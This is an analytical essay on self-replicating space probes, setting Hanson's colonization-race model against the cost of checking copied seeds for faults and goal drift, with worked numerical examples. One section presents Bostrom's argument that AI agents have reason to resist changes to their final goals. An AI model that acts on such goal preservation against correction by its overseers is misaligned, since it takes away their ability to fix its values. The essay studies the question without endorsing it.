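# Careful copying against speed in a race to colonize space

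## Why might careful copying lose a colonization race?

A self-replicating spacecraft is a machine that flies to another star, builds copies of itself from the material there, and launches the copies toward further stars. Nobody has built one. The mathematician John von Neumann showed that a machine able to construct any device, including itself, is possible in theory, and in 1980 Robert Freitas worked out how a starship might carry one. His payload was a 450-tonne robotic factory that would grow to full capacity after landing. *Self-replicating probes are imminent* (Ellery, 2022) lists the factory's parts, which include excavators, chemical processors, assembly robots and "verification testers", so the design set aside some of the factory for checking. Checking takes time and material, though, and a colonist with rivals may have little of either to spare. The question is whether colonists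 that take care to copy themselves accurately can compete with colonists that don't.

Much of the vocabulary comes from the economist Robin Hanson. His *Burning the Cosmic Commons* (1998) describes space as mostly empty, with scattered oases, which are places with usable resources, such as star systems. A seed is a self-replicating craft sent to found a colony at an oasis. The colony grows and then launches its own seeds. A founding colonist and all its descendants form a lineage, and the frontier is the moving outer edge of the region they have settled. How fast a lineage spreads depends partly on how fast its seeds fly and partly on its generation time, which is the time from the founding of one colony to the founding of its offspring colony. Generation time includes growth, launch, flight and any checking that delays them.

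### Why a replicator would check its copies

The reason to check comes from the theory of goal-directed agents. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) argued that an agent is more likely to achieve its present final goals, the ones it pursues for their own sake, if it still has them in the future. It therefore has a reason now to prevent changes to those goals, which Bostrom calls goal-content integrity. It can still revise its subgoals freely as it learns. A seed whose final goal is to build habitats around every star should be ready to change its mind about which asteroid to mine, but it has reason to resist losing interest in habitats.

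Bostrom was refining an idea of the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro, who concluded in *The basic AI drives* (2008) that almost all self-improving systems would guard against changes to their utility functions (the numerical weightings that encode their preferences), but that a few exceptional systems would not. Both were writing about artificial agents, and a seed that has to run a mine and a factory light years from its makers would be such an agent.

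For an agent that copies itself, the argument extends to its copies. Bostrom points out that software agents can switch bodies or make exact duplicates, so the survival of any one body may matter little to them. He suggests that for some purposes it would be better to treat such agents as "teleological threads", identified by their final values rather than by their bodies or memories. A seed is in this position because its descendants will do nearly everything its lineage ever does, and they will act on whatever goals they turn out to have. An offspring with altered goals takes an oasis away from the parent's project and may become a rival. So the parent has a reason for verification, meaning any test of an offspring's design, hardware or goals before it may reproduce.

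An agent's reason to preserve its final goals can be outweighed. Bostrom lists cases in which an agent would change them on purpose, such as to make itself a trustworthy partner or because it has a final goal about what sort of agent to be. An agent also has an instrumental reason to drop part of a goal if storing or processing that part takes a lot of resources compared with the chance that it will ever make a difference. Goal-content integrity therefore uses resources even when an agent is alone, and competition could make that a greater disadvantage.

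### The argument

The case against careful copying rests on four premises.

1. Checking an offspring costs time or resources. Time spent on tests delays the launch, and resources spent on them cannot go into more seeds or faster ones.
2. An unclaimed oasis goes to whichever seed arrives first.
3. Small differences in speed compound over the generations.
4. Copying without checks lets through changes in final goals as well as other errors.

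If the first three hold, a lineage that skips verification should pull ahead of one that verifies and take most of the territory. If the fourth also holds, that lineage will no longer have its founder's original goals. This change in goals over generations is called value drift, whether it happens at random or because selection favours it.

A delay that is small in any one generation compounds over many. Suppose a generation takes 100 years without checking and 104 with it. After 2,600 years the careful lineage has completed 25 generations and the careless one 26. If every colony founds two more, the careless lineage is then founding twice as many colonies as the careful one, and after 5,200 years four times as many.

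The argument also assumes that a careless lineage exists, which may be a modest assumption. Even a careful founder might have careless descendants, because each seed has to copy the instruction to verify along with everything else. A seed that loses this instruction launches sooner and no longer runs the test that might have caught the same fault in its offspring.

### Faults of function and faults of value

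Some copying errors reduce functional fidelity, which is how reliably offspring can fly, build and reproduce as their parent did. If an error in the drawings for a braking engine leaves an offspring unable to stop at its target star, it founds no colony and does not pass the error on. No inspector is needed to remove the error, although the parent has wasted a seed.

Value fidelity is how reliably offspring keep their parent's final goals. Suppose a seed's makers wanted it to survey planets and leave inhabited ones alone, but a copying error deletes the second goal from its offspring. The offspring flies, mines and copies itself as well as its parent did, and it passes every test of its engines, but it and its descendants strip inhabited worlds for material.

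Both kinds of copying error have been studied. Ellery cites Axel Kowald's argument that mutations would accumulate until the probes stopped working, and Duncan Forgan's model in which some probes mutate into predators on the rest. Probes that broke down as Kowald describes would lose a race, so checking that copies work helps a lineage compete, at least until a further check loses more seeds than it saves. Checking that copies keep the same goals gives no such advantage if a changed goal would leave speed and reproduction unaffected. The argument against careful copying is therefore strongest for checks on goals.

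### The dispute over alien probes

The worry developed in a debate about extraterrestrials. In 1975 Michael Hart pointed out that a civilization moving at a tenth of the speed of light could spread through the Galaxy in as little as 650,000 years. Centauri Dreams' *The Intergalactic Fermi Problem* (2026) compares this with the Sun's age of 4.6 billion years. In 1980 the mathematical physicist Frank Tipler added self-replicating probes to the argument. He wrote that a civilization would need to pay for only a few probes, and the others would go out "with no further expense to the original species" (quoted in Centauri Dreams' *Interstellar Probes Moving Beyond Bracewell*, 2026). Tipler allowed 300 million years for filling the Galaxy, which is still short compared with the Galaxy's age. He argued that if other technological civilizations existed, their probes should already be here. He saw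 none and concluded that there are no such civilizations.

Tipler published a short version of his argument in Physics Today, and some of the replies in *Extraterrestrial intelligence*, a set of letters the magazine printed in March 1982, objected to what it assumed about copying. The physicist Gregory Benford wrote that no template can assure exact reproduction, that cosmic rays would steadily alter the machines, and that they could "malfunction and change their motivations". He expected a wise society to keep any such machines within a few hundred parsecs of home (a parsec is a little over three light years). Henriette, John and Miroslav Nadj predicted that the probes' mechanism for recognizing their siblings would eventually fail, and that some probes would then cannibalize others as convenient raw material. This case is hard to fit into the distinction between function and value, because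 a probe that cannot recognize its siblings may have exactly the same goals as its parent and still take them apart. The Nadjs also held that infallible self-repair would require infinite energy. This is an extreme form of the premise that checking takes resources, but it applies only to perfect repair, and a lineage might get by with much less.

Carl Sagan and William Newman made the best-known reply in *The Solipsist Approach to Extraterrestrial Intelligence* (1983). *The Fermi Paradox, Self-Replicating Probes, and the Interstellar Transportation Bandwidth* (Wiley, 2011) summarizes their argument that a wise and cautious civilization would never develop self-replicating probes, because a mutation might lead the probes to destroy the home world or to reproduce without limit until they had converted the matter of the Galaxy into more probes. On this view, the absence of probes is evidence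 that civilizations are prudent, and the Galaxy may hold plenty of them.

The reply works only if every civilization capable of building the probes is prudent, since a single exception would fill the Galaxy. Sagan and Newman expected something close to universal prudence. In a passage that Hanson quotes, they argued that aggressive civilizations do not long survive the invention of apocalyptic weapons, so those that last long enough to colonize are the least inclined to conquest. This argument relies on selection before departure, whereas Hanson's relies on selection afterwards, at the frontier, which could act on the descendants of even a peaceful founder if their values vary.

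According to Wiley, Tipler conceded in the 1980 paper that mutation was a danger, but replied that engineers, unlike evolution, can build in restrictions that make any mutant stillborn. Wiley adds that filling the Galaxy takes about 100 billion replications, roughly one for each star. A human body goes through some 10,000 trillion cell divisions in a lifetime, a hundred thousand times as many, yet many people never develop cancer. This comparison assumes that copying a probe is no more error-prone than copying a cell, which nobody knows. It also leaves out that a mutant probe can found a lineage, whereas a cancer dies with its host.

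Wiley further argues that a truly advanced probe would be intelligent enough to recognize when one of its offspring was severely and harmfully abnormal. He may be right, but inspecting offspring is a form of verification, and the race argument is that a probe that takes time to verify its copies might lose to one that doesn't.

The older dispute continued in 2026, when David Kipping extended Hart's and Tipler's reasoning from one galaxy to the whole observable universe, as Centauri Dreams reports. His model is deliberately simple and leaves probe mutation for others to add. Sagan and Newman questioned whether a careful civilization would launch at all, while the race argument is about whether care can last after somebody has launched.

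### Where the premises are open to dispute

Checking copies may take few resources. Ellery (2024) argues in *Self-Replicating Probes Are a Reliable Strategy for ETI* that error-correcting codes can keep copying errors as low as required, and that repairing digital information takes far fewer resources than the physical repair that living cells depend on. These codes protect a stored program from corruption, but they may not fully protect a lineage's goals if those goals depend partly on what a seed learns after it is activated.

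The first seeds to reach an oasis may not keep it. Hanson assumes they would, because property rights in empty oases would be hard to enforce against seeds travelling at a substantial fraction of the speed of light. He leaves aside differences in how hard oases are to defend. If a later, better-equipped arrival could evict the first, speed would matter less.

Compounding depends on the number of generations, and estimates of that number differ widely. Ellery calculates that 24 generations, with two offspring per probe, would give 424 billion probes, enough for the entire Galaxy. That calculation ignores distance. Ellery also assumes that a flight lasts about a century at a tenth of light speed, which covers ten light years, so a lineage would need 10,000 generations to cross a galaxy 100,000 light years wide. If one copying in 10,000 altered a seed's final goals, and no later error restored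 them, 99.8 percent of lines of descent would still have the original goals after 24 generations and about 37 percent after 10,000. Longer flights would reduce the number of generations, and *Space races* contrasts Hanson's model, in which short settlement distances mean many generations and strong evolutionary pressure, with long-range colonization in few generations, where competition might favour other strategies.

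Colonies also cannot keep doubling in number for long. A lineage soon fills the stars within reach and then grows only at its edge, so a shorter generation time gives it a lead in distance rather than an ever larger multiple of its rival's colonies. Carl Shulman imagined a similar race on the blog Reflective Disequilibrium (2012), between two neighbouring civilizations that start to expand at about the same time. The Eudaimonians want to turn star systems into happy lives, and the Locusts want only to expand as fast as possible. Shulman asked how large the Locusts' advantage would be. A small one might leave the Eudaimonians with a great deal of territory.

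Goals might also stay the same without much checking if errors in them are rare or if most such errors cripple the seed. Ellery expects mutation to bring "abject failure" far more often than improved performance, because engineered systems are brittle. This is reassuring about mutants that would have to outperform their parents, but a seed with altered goals only has to perform as well as its parent.

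The whole argument assumes that lineages compete. In Hanson's *Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier* (2008), the mix of strategies among future colonists depends on how strongly they coordinate during a crucial era, and selection determines the mix where they do not coordinate. Colonists who could enforce a common standard of copying would face no penalty for keeping it. There would also be no race under a singleton, Bostrom's term for a world order with a single highest-level decision-maker and no rivals able to challenge it.

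## What wins at the frontier in Hanson's model?

*Burning the Cosmic Commons* argues that selection may determine how colonists behave at the frontier if they cannot hold one another to a common standard. Hanson thought that astronomers relied too much on intuition when they argued over whether advanced civilizations would want to expand. He supposed instead that colonists want many different things, and asked which of them would still be at the leading edge after the colonization wave had travelled a long way. His answer is those whose lineages can sustain the highest average speed. That speed depends on how long colonies grow before they launch seeds, how far the seeds fly and how many survive.

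### Speed and survival

Suppose that each colony launches its seeds toward oases a distance x away. Hanson writes the generation time as

T = s + δ + x/v

Here s is the time a colony spends growing before it launches, δ is the time a seed needs to stop at its new oasis, and x/v is the flight time at speed v. The lineage advances x each generation, so its average speed is x/T. This is always lower than the seeds' speed, because the lineage makes no progress while a colony is growing.

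A later model, in *The Fermi Paradox and the Aurora Effect* (Carroll-Nellenback, Frank and colleagues, 2019), uses the same formula for a different purpose. It describes how settlement would spread through a galaxy of moving stars and deliberately makes no assumptions about the settlers' motives. Where suitable stars are plentiful and evenly spaced, the frontier's speed is the length of a hop divided by the sum of the flight time and the interval between launches. Suppose hops are ten light-years long and a colony needs 100 years to prepare a launch. At one percent of the speed of light, a flight takes 1,000 years and the frontier moves at about 91 percent of the ships' speed. At half the speed of light, a flight takes 20 years and the frontier moves at only a sixth of the ships' speed. Preparation time therefore matters much more to a lineage with fast ships.

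A fast lineage also has to avoid dying out. In Hanson's model, a colony that has grown for a time s has resources R left after it has paid for a launch site. Each seed costs C, so the colony can launch R/C seeds. Some of them fail in flight, and A is the number that a colony has to launch for one to survive on average. The expected number of seeds that each colony delivers to the next generation is then

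G = R / (C · A)

Colonists can raise their average speed by launching sooner, flying farther between stops or building faster seeds. Each of these tends to lower G. A colony that launches sooner has fewer resources for building seeds, seeds that fly farther are more likely to fail on the way, and faster seeds take more resources to build. If G falls below 1, the lineage shrinks with every generation and eventually disappears from the front. The winning strategy is therefore the one with the highest average speed, x/T, for which G is at least 1.

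### Why only one seed survives

At a stable leading edge, G equals exactly 1. Suppose instead that each colony at the front delivered two seeds to new oases. The lineage needs only one to keep going, so some of its descendants could trade part of the surplus for speed by launching a little sooner or aiming a little farther. They would pull ahead of the others, and they would still grow in number as long as each of their colonies had more than one successor on average. They would soon become the leading edge, and their own descendants could overtake them in the same way. This continues until G falls to 1, when any lineage that went faster would die out.

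A colony may launch ten seeds or ten trillion, but on average only one of them founds a new colony. In *The Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier*, Hanson compares this to plants, which may scatter thousands of seeds for each one that survives to scatter its own.

Lineages at the very edge therefore do not multiply. In the earlier example, each careful or careless colony founded two more, but in Hanson's model colonists at the edge would already have traded any such surplus for speed. The number of colonies grows behind the edge, where each generation on average falls a little further back and has more successors. The result is exact only for a flat front. When the front is round, each generation has a larger volume to fill, and Hanson expects colonists to slow down a little so that more of their seeds survive.

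### An example with numbers

The numbers in this example are illustrative and do not come from Hanson. Suppose that a colony's resources grow as the cube of its age in years, so that R = s³, and that seeds fly at half the speed of light and lose no time stopping. Seeds fail at a constant rate, and a colony has to launch e^(0.3x) of them for one to survive a flight of x light-years. Each seed takes about 3,186 units of resources, a figure chosen so that the answer comes out in round numbers. For any growth time, the longest hop a colony can make is the one that exactly one seed survives.

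| Growth time (years) | Seeds launched | Longest affordable hop (light-years) | Generation time (years) | Frontier speed (fraction of light speed) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 2.5 | 3.1 | 26 | 0.117 |
| 30 | 8.5 | 7.1 | 44 | 0.161 |
| 40 | 20 | 10.0 | 60 | 0.167 |
| 50 | 39 | 12.2 | 74 | 0.164 |
| 80 | 161 | 16.9 | 114 | 0.149 |

The best strategy is to grow for 40 years, launch about 20 seeds and send them ten light-years. A generation then takes 60 years, and the frontier advances at a sixth of the speed of light, a third of the seeds' speed.

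The optimum is the point at which an extra light-year would take as long as the average light-year. After 40 years, the colony's resources are growing by 7.5 percent a year. The number of seeds it needs rises with the length of the flight, at a rate of 30 percent per light-year, so one more light-year requires roughly four more years of growth, plus two more years of flight. The total of six years equals the lineage's average per light-year.

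Leaving as soon as possible does not win this race. A colony that launches after 20 years completes a generation in less than half the time, but it has the resources for so few seeds that it must aim for very close oases, and its lineage falls behind. Hanson proves more generally that if seeds fail at a constant rate per light-year, colonists at the leading edge do not launch until their local growth rate has begun to slow. He suggests that the same may apply to the first colonists to leave our solar system.

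Having more surviving offspring doesn't keep a lineage at the frontier either. Suppose a colony grew for the same 40 years but sent its seeds only eight light-years. About 1.8 of its 20 seeds would survive, so its lineage would multiply, but it would advance at a seventh of the speed of light and lose its place at the front.

The example also shows why colonists would stop so often. To cross 100 light-years in a single flight, a colony would have to grow for about 324,000 years before it could launch the roughly ten trillion seeds needed. Ten shorter hops would cover the same distance in 600 years. This result depends heavily on the failure rate, and much safer flights would favour the long-range settlement that *Space races* contrasts with Hanson's model.

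### The value of a hardy seed

Because so many seeds die, colonists at the leading edge should devote a lot of resources to making seeds that are more likely to survive. Hanson calculates that a trillion plain seeds are worth as much as a million seeds that fail half as often per light-year, or a thousand that fail a quarter as often.

These ratios follow from a constant failure rate. Suppose only one plain seed in a trillion survives the whole flight. The two halves are equally dangerous, so one seed in a million survives the first half, and one in a million of those survives the second. A seed with half the failure rate faces as much danger over the whole flight as a plain seed faces over half of it, so its chance of surviving is one in a million.

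When flights are safer, it is worth spending fewer extra resources on a hardier seed. In the example above, one plain seed in 20 survives, while about one in 4.5 would survive with half the failure rate. With the same growth time and hop, a colony could use 4.5 times as many resources on each hardier seed and still have one survivor. If hardier seeds took no more resources to make than plain ones, the best hop would double to 20 light-years, and the frontier speed would rise from a sixth to a quarter of the speed of light.

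Hanson adds that the same ratios apply to any innovation that halves the losses everywhere along the route. He counts internal failures among the causes of loss, along with collisions with dust and cosmic rays. Careful manufacture could therefore help as much as thicker shielding, and a colonist in a race has a strong incentive to build seeds well.

### Burning the cosmic commons

The oases ahead of the frontier are a commons that nobody owns and anybody may take. Colonists who save resources for later, or spend them on art or comfort, have less to put into seeds, and other colonists reach the next oases before them. Over time, the only colonists left at the frontier are those who spend nearly everything on moving forward. Hanson compares the result to a wildfire, which burns the kindling to ash but leaves the slow-burning trunks mostly untouched.

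Hanson (1999), in *Burning Cosmic Commons*, says colonists would use up whatever allows a newly landed seed to grow quickly into a site that can launch more seeds. If seeds grew faster in comets than in asteroids, for example, the colonization wave might leave behind systems with many asteroids and few comets. Resources that take a long time to exploit might survive. Hanson cites a survey of 230 nearby Sun-like stars that found local matter was intercepting less than one percent of each star's light. His model could explain this even if colonists had once passed through, because collecting most of a star's light might yield benefits too slowly to interest them.

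Hanson's model implies that frontier colonists would give no weight to the resources they waste, however large the waste. Hanson does not estimate what share of an oasis's resources they would consume, and his model is compatible with a small share, though the phrase "burning the cosmic commons" may suggest that a race would destroy most of the universe's resources.

The model also implies that a region crossed by a colonization wave should lack fast-growth resources that physics would lead us to expect there, and might contain abandoned mines and the remains of failed seeds. A "wall" of fresh activity should be visible at some distance, perhaps a very large one. In 1998 Hanson wrote that nobody had yet looked carefully enough to observe these things or rule them out, so his evidence for the model was mostly theoretical.

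Other writers have treated the scenario as a warning. *Against the Empire* (2008) calls it "almost a reductio ad absurdum for expansionism" and argues that we must avoid the danger, since we are aware of it so early. This is a good reason for a civilization not to start such a race, but colonists already in one cannot leave it without giving up their place at the front. Assadi, in *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, includes "Malthusian space colonization" among his examples of futures that competition would bring about and almost nobody would have chosen.

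### Life at the frontier and behind it

In the 2008 chapter, Hanson used the same analysis to describe how our descendants might live in a million years. He calls the colonists at the leading edge rapacious, and also "hardscrapple", meaning that their lives are tough and without luxuries. They grow their colonies as fast as they can and neglect what happens to an oasis after the seeds have gone. They all choose similar oases, stay for similar lengths of time and launch similar seeds, because anyone with a noticeably slower strategy has already fallen behind. Hanson thinks their lives would be as hard as those of most wild animals, or of most people in history who lived at subsistence level, though he adds that they could still find value, nobility and happiness in them.

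Most colonists would not stay at the edge for long. Seeds land a little early or a little late, and even the descendants of the fastest colonists gradually fall behind through bad luck. By then others have taken the best oases, so they settle for poorer ones, stay longer and send out more seeds at lower speeds. They also take bigger gambles, because only an unlikely success would return them to the front. They hurry to gain position rather than to save time as such. Hanson finds that colonists in a steadily moving wave would wait indefinitely for an investment to pay off, as long as its returns kept up with the wave.

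The two works differ on what happens far behind the frontier. In the 1998 paper, colonists who remain at an oasis after its main launch may want to leave as soon as possible, and the region they leave behind is nearly empty. In the chapter, Hanson points out that a lineage could divert a tiny fraction of its resources to colonists who stay at oases far behind the front and still remain competitive for a long time. Even a few such colonists could develop the empty oases around them and fill the region with life. They would also be hard to dislodge, because sending an invasion between stars would use more resources than the invaders could gain.

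The race continues even though defenders have an advantage, because it is for empty oases, which have no defenders. Assadi suggests that a strong defensive advantage could let local authorities ignore competitive pressure, and the colonists who stay put in Hanson's chapter are in roughly this position. But by ignoring the race, they give up their influence over who settles the empty oases.

Nearly all colonized territory eventually lies behind the frontier. In Hanson's account, its inhabitants descend mainly from colonists who passed through with the frontier and left somebody behind. Competition at the frontier selects only weakly against leaving anyone behind, and he concludes that the choices of those who stay could be "somewhat arbitrary". A lineage might therefore race as hard as its rivals and still use most of its territory for its founder's purposes, but only if those purposes survived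 all the copying on the way.

### What the model assumes

Hanson estimates at least a 5 percent chance that his assumptions will apply well to at least 5 percent of our descendants in a million years, though this is a personal judgment, not a calculation. He and several colleagues relied on a similar selection effect in *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare* (2021). They acknowledge that any one civilization may have only a tiny chance of expanding in this way, but argue that a few exceptions could still have a vastly disproportionate effect on the universe.

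The main assumptions are these:

- Nobody can enforce property rights in virgin oases, so each one goes to whoever lands first.
- Technology has stopped improving much, and nearly everyone has access to it. Otherwise colonists who started late with better seeds might overtake the leaders.
- Neighbouring oases gain little by pooling their resources. Hanson concedes that on Earth people far behind a frontier have recently competed well against those on it, and he attributes this to economies of scale that colonists in space would not have.
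- The race lasts for many generations, which gives small differences in speed time to matter.
- There is enough "diversity or mutability of colonist values", and colonies are free to act on their differences, as they would be once they had outrun any central control.
- Descendants tend to have personalities similar to those of their ancestors.

The last two assumptions are in tension. Colonists must differ, or there is no faster strategy for selection to favour. They must also pass on what makes them fast, because a fast colony whose offspring behave at random gains no lasting lead. Hanson therefore assumes that colonists copy their strategy for colonizing fairly well, but not necessarily their other goals. The 2021 paper makes a related point about the history of life on Earth, where selection has often favoured behaviour that helps colonization, and individuals' motives are "mostly irrelevant"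 to the effect.

The possibility that values change helps to justify Hanson's model, but its equations assume that all colonists have the same preferences and technology, and that their offspring inherit both unchanged. He mentions mutation as one possible origin of a second, slower wave of colonists, who would live on resources that the first wave had passed over. If the second wave started at the same place and time as the first and moved at 79 percent of its speed, it would reach about half the volume. Hanson leaves the "possible selection-induced drift in colonist preferences" to future research.

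The model thus contains no copying errors and no verification, and the argument about careful copying is an extension of it. The extension is easy because each effect of a check fits an existing term. Checking before launch adds to s, the time a colony spends on the ground, and would slow the frontier unless something made up for it. It also raises C, the resources needed for each seed. If the check prevents faults that would have killed seeds in flight, it lowers A, the number of seeds a colony must launch for each survivor. Given the high value of hardy seeds, the benefit of a good check on function might be many times greater than the time and resources it takes. A check that catches only altered goals adds to s or C without lowering A.

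## How much territory does checking cost?

How much a lineage slows down depends on how long each check takes compared with a generation. In the earlier example, a generation lasts 60 years, with 40 years of growth followed by a 20-year flight over ten light-years. If every colony spends τ years on checks before it launches, the lineage loses about τ/60 of its speed. A day of checking slows the lineage by about 0.005 percent, a month by 0.14 percent and a year by 1.6 percent.

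These figures and the calculations based on them below are illustrations, not forecasts, and they depend heavily on the generation time. Armstrong and Sandberg's *Eternity in six hours* (2013) says that Freitas's 1980 probe needed 500 years to copy itself, mostly because it gathered fuel slowly. If such a probe also spent a century in flight, a month-long check would slow its lineage by only 0.014 percent.

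### Where two lineages meet

A lineage that is 0.14 percent slower than its rival can lose much more than 0.14 percent of the territory. Suppose that careful colonists hold a long, straight frontier that advances at speed v₂. One colony on it stops checking, and its descendants advance at the higher speed v₁. After a time t, the careful colonists have moved forward by v₂t, while the careless ones have spread out from their starting point to a distance of v₁t. By Pythagoras's theorem, the boundary between them has moved sideways by

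√(v₁² − v₂²) · t

If the careless colonists travel 1 percent faster, they will have advanced 101 light-years when the careful ones have advanced 100. Their lead is only one light-year, but their territory extends √(101² − 100²), or about 14 light-years, to each side. The leading part of a large circle is nearly flat, so a small lead at the centre covers a wide stretch of frontier. For small speed gaps, this width grows with the square root of the gap, so a gap one hundredth the size still gives a tenth of the width.

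On a round frontier the boundary moves sideways at the same speed, but the circle keeps growing, so each light-year gained corresponds to a smaller angle. While the careful front advances from r to r + dr, the boundary turns through an angle of √((v₁/v₂)² − 1) · dr/r. If the careless lineage starts when the settled region has radius R₀, then by the time the radius is R the boundary on each side has swept through

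φ = √((v₁/v₂)² − 1) · ln(R/R₀)

This curve is a logarithmic spiral, like the shell of a nautilus, so the careless lineage gains as much angle while the radius grows from 10 to 100 light-years as it does while the radius grows from 1,000 to 10,000.

In *Selective sweeps in growing microbial colonies* (2012), Korolev, Müller and colleagues derived the formula and tested it on baker's yeast. A yeast colony on a Petri dish grows almost entirely at its edge, so its interior preserves a record of which strain arrived first. They mixed ordinary yeast with a few cells of a mutant that grew faster because it lacked the machinery for mating, which takes energy to maintain. The mutant resembles a colonist that gives up a check that slows it down. The mutants formed widening sectors, and logarithmic spirals fitted the boundaries of established sectors very closely.

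Seven ways of measuring the mutant's advantage gave results from 10 to 23 percent, with four between 16 and 18 percent. The mutant's advantage is about ten times what a colonist would gain by skipping a year's check. The experiment is good evidence for the shape of the boundary, but weaker evidence that the formula stays accurate when the advantage is tiny.

### A disc the size of the Galaxy

Suppose a settled disc grows from a radius of 10 light-years to 50,000, roughly the radius of the Milky Way. At the start, the careless lineage is a single colony on the edge, and everyone else checks. Suitable stars are evenly spaced, both lineages have the same technology, and nobody takes an oasis someone else has settled.

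| Check per generation | Speed lost | Careless lineage's share of the edge | Careless lineage's share of the area |
|---|---|---|---|
| One day | 0.005% | 2.6% | 2.4% |
| One month | 0.14% | 14% | 13% |
| One year | 1.6% | 50% | 47% |

The shares of the area are a little smaller because the careless sector was narrower when the disc was small. A year-long check takes 365 times as long as a day-long one but loses only about 19 times as much territory. With a check of about four years, the two arms of the spiral would meet on the far side just as the disc reached its full size, and the careful lineage would have no frontier left.

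In this example, then, the race argument is right that a careless lineage gains territory, but colonists who check for a month in every generation still hold about 87 percent of the disc after some 5,000 generations.

The result depends on when careless lineages appear and how many there are. If one appears when the radius is already 1,000 light-years, its share of the edge falls to 1.2 percent for a day's check, 7 percent for a month's and 23 percent for a year's. But ten careless lineages starting at well-separated points would take ten times as much as one, until their sectors met. Careful colonists could then lose a quarter of the edge with a day's check. How often they produce careless offspring may therefore matter as much as how long they spend on checks.

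Two rivals might instead start as neighbours, each with one colony, ten light-years apart. If they were equally fast, they would split the disc down the middle. If one checks, the boundary bends toward it, and once the faster lineage has half the directions around its neighbour, the rest of the boundary follows the same spiral. By 50,000 light-years, the careful neighbour has 49 percent of the edge if it checks for a day per generation, 41 percent for a month and 10 percent for a year. The result for a year is much worse than in the table because the careful colonists there began with nearly the whole frontier.

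Careful colonists lose less territory by checking if they can spread in three dimensions. The careless colonists' sector is then a cone, and a narrow cone takes up a much smaller share of a sphere than a narrow wedge does of a disc. With the same radii and a single careless colony at the start, careful colonists lose about 0.2 percent of the sphere's surface with a one-day check and about 5 percent with a one-month check, but they still lose half with a one-year check. The Galaxy's disc is around a thousand light-years thick, so early expansion within it would be closer to this case.

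### Luck and conquest

The formula treats the frontier as a smooth line, which is a poor description when the speed gap is very small. With a one-day check, the careless lineage ends up only 2.3 light-years ahead after a journey of 50,000. That is less than a quarter of a hop, yet the formula gives the careless lineage a sector about 8,100 light-years wide at the edge. Uneven distances between stars, or a few failed landings, could easily matter more than that lead.

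Boundaries between lineages also move by chance. *Competition at the front of expanding populations* (Eraso and Kardar, 2026) describes how random growth roughens a frontier and makes the boundaries on it wander, even when the competitors are equally fast. The typical distance grows as time to the power 2/3. For a rough comparison, suppose that a boundary on a straight frontier wanders by one hop in its first generation. After 5,000 generations it would typically have wandered about 290 hops. Over the same period, a day's check would move it steadily by about 50 hops, a month's by 260 and a year's by 920. On these numbers, chance would matter more than a day's check and about as much as a month's, while a year's check would clearly hold a lineage back.

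A careless lineage can also die out by chance while it is small. Korolev and colleagues' formula leaves out this stage because it starts once a sector exists. They note that a faster strain at first dies out by chance in most places. The same should hold for a careless colony at Hanson's frontier, where each colony has on average one surviving successor and many have none. The shares in the table therefore apply only to a careless lineage that survives this stage.

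The faster lineage may not win if colonists can take occupied territory. Swartz, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Competition on the edge of an expanding population*, modelled two types that differ in how fast they expand and how well they compete where they meet. They found that the outcome could depend on expansion speed, local competition, or both. In some cases the slower type displaced its faster neighbour from the side, leaving a V-shaped dent in the frontier where it had taken over. A careful lineage could win the same way if it was good at capturing its neighbours' colonies.

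But colonists may rarely get the chance. *Space races* assumes that nobody can profitably seize a claimed system, because the defenders could destroy the system's resources and the invader would have wasted the resources it used to get there. The paper makes an exception for invaders who want something other than resources. A careful lineage might be such an invader if it cared enough about stopping colonists whose goals had changed.

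### When a check pays for itself

A check that removes fatal defects can make up for the time it takes. In Hanson's model, using more resources to make each seed has the same effect on a lineage as losing more seeds in flight, so we can compare the time spent on a check with the seeds it saves.

In the example, a 40-year-old colony's resources grow by 7.5 percent a year. If each seed takes 1 percent more resources to build, the colony has to grow for about seven more weeks to build the same number, which lengthens the generation by 0.22 percent and slows the frontier by the same amount. Shortening its hops instead would gain the colony almost nothing, because its hop length was already the best available.

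Now suppose that a fraction f of seeds have a defect that will kill them. To launch the same number of sound seeds, the colony has to build 1/(1 − f) times as many, as if each seed had become more expensive by that factor. A colony that skips a check can use the time to grow, so a check is worthwhile only if it saves more seeds than the extra growth would have paid for:

- A day's check pays for itself if it removes fatal defects from about one seed in 5,000.
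- A month's check has to remove them from about 0.6 percent of seeds.
- A year's check has to remove them from about 7 percent.

Competition therefore favours colonists who keep testing until another day of tests would catch a fatal defect in fewer than about one seed in 5,000, rather than colonists who skip all checks. A lineage falls behind if it tests less than this, because it loses too many seeds, or if it tests more, because it launches too late.

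These break-even points assume the colony can repair a faulty seed using almost no resources. If it can only throw the seed away, the check saves much less, because the colony has already used the materials and has no more sound seeds than before. The check would still save the launch energy, which might be most of the total for a fast seed. The calculation also assumes the colony stops growing while it tests. A colony that could test some seeds while building others would lose less time.

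None of this helps with a change of goals that leaves a seed working as well as before. Finding and correcting such a change does not increase the number of seeds that arrive. If colonists spend a month per generation checking goals alone, they lose the full 0.14 percent of their speed, however many altered seeds they catch. They would do better with a test that finds both kinds of fault at once, such as comparing the seed's entire stored program with its parent's. Catching the functional faults might then justify the whole test.

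### Checking during the flight

A colony can avoid most of the delay if it launches its seeds first and checks them afterwards. It would build each seed with a lock that prevents it from reproducing, then send a signal to open the lock once the seed had passed the check. The signal travels at the speed of light, faster than the seed, so it can leave much later and still arrive in time.

For a hop of length x at speed v, the parent has x/v − x/c years to finish its checks, where c is the speed of light. In the example, the seed flies for 20 years and the signal takes ten, so the parent can check for up to ten years without delaying the next generation. If colonists spent those ten years checking on the ground instead, they would expand about a seventh more slowly.

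A faster seed leaves its parent less time to check the copy. Over ten light-years, the parent has 90 years if the seed flies at a tenth of the speed of light, but only 13 months at nine-tenths and about five weeks at 99 percent. The parent can gain more time by locking only the launch of further seeds. A newly landed seed could then start to build its colony while it waited for the signal, which in the example could leave as late as 50 years after the seed did. But an unverified colony might then have 40 years to build up an industry before anybody decided whether to trust it.

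The parent can hardly inspect a seed after launch, but it could keep an exact copy of the seed's program and study how it behaves in simulations, or build a twin of the seed and test that. It would have plenty of resources for this work, because in Hanson's model nothing the parent does after launching its seeds affects the position of the frontier. These tests are better for checking goals than hardware. A twin would not reveal a cracked fuel tank in the original, and the parent could not repair the tank anyway. But the parent might be able to correct a fault in the program by sending new instructions along with the signal.

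The lock also requires a receiver on each seed, and some seeds will miss the signal because the receiver or the parent colony fails. A missed signal has the same effect as a fatal defect. If more than about 0.6 percent of seeds missed the signal, the lineage would lose more speed than it would by spending a month checking on the ground.

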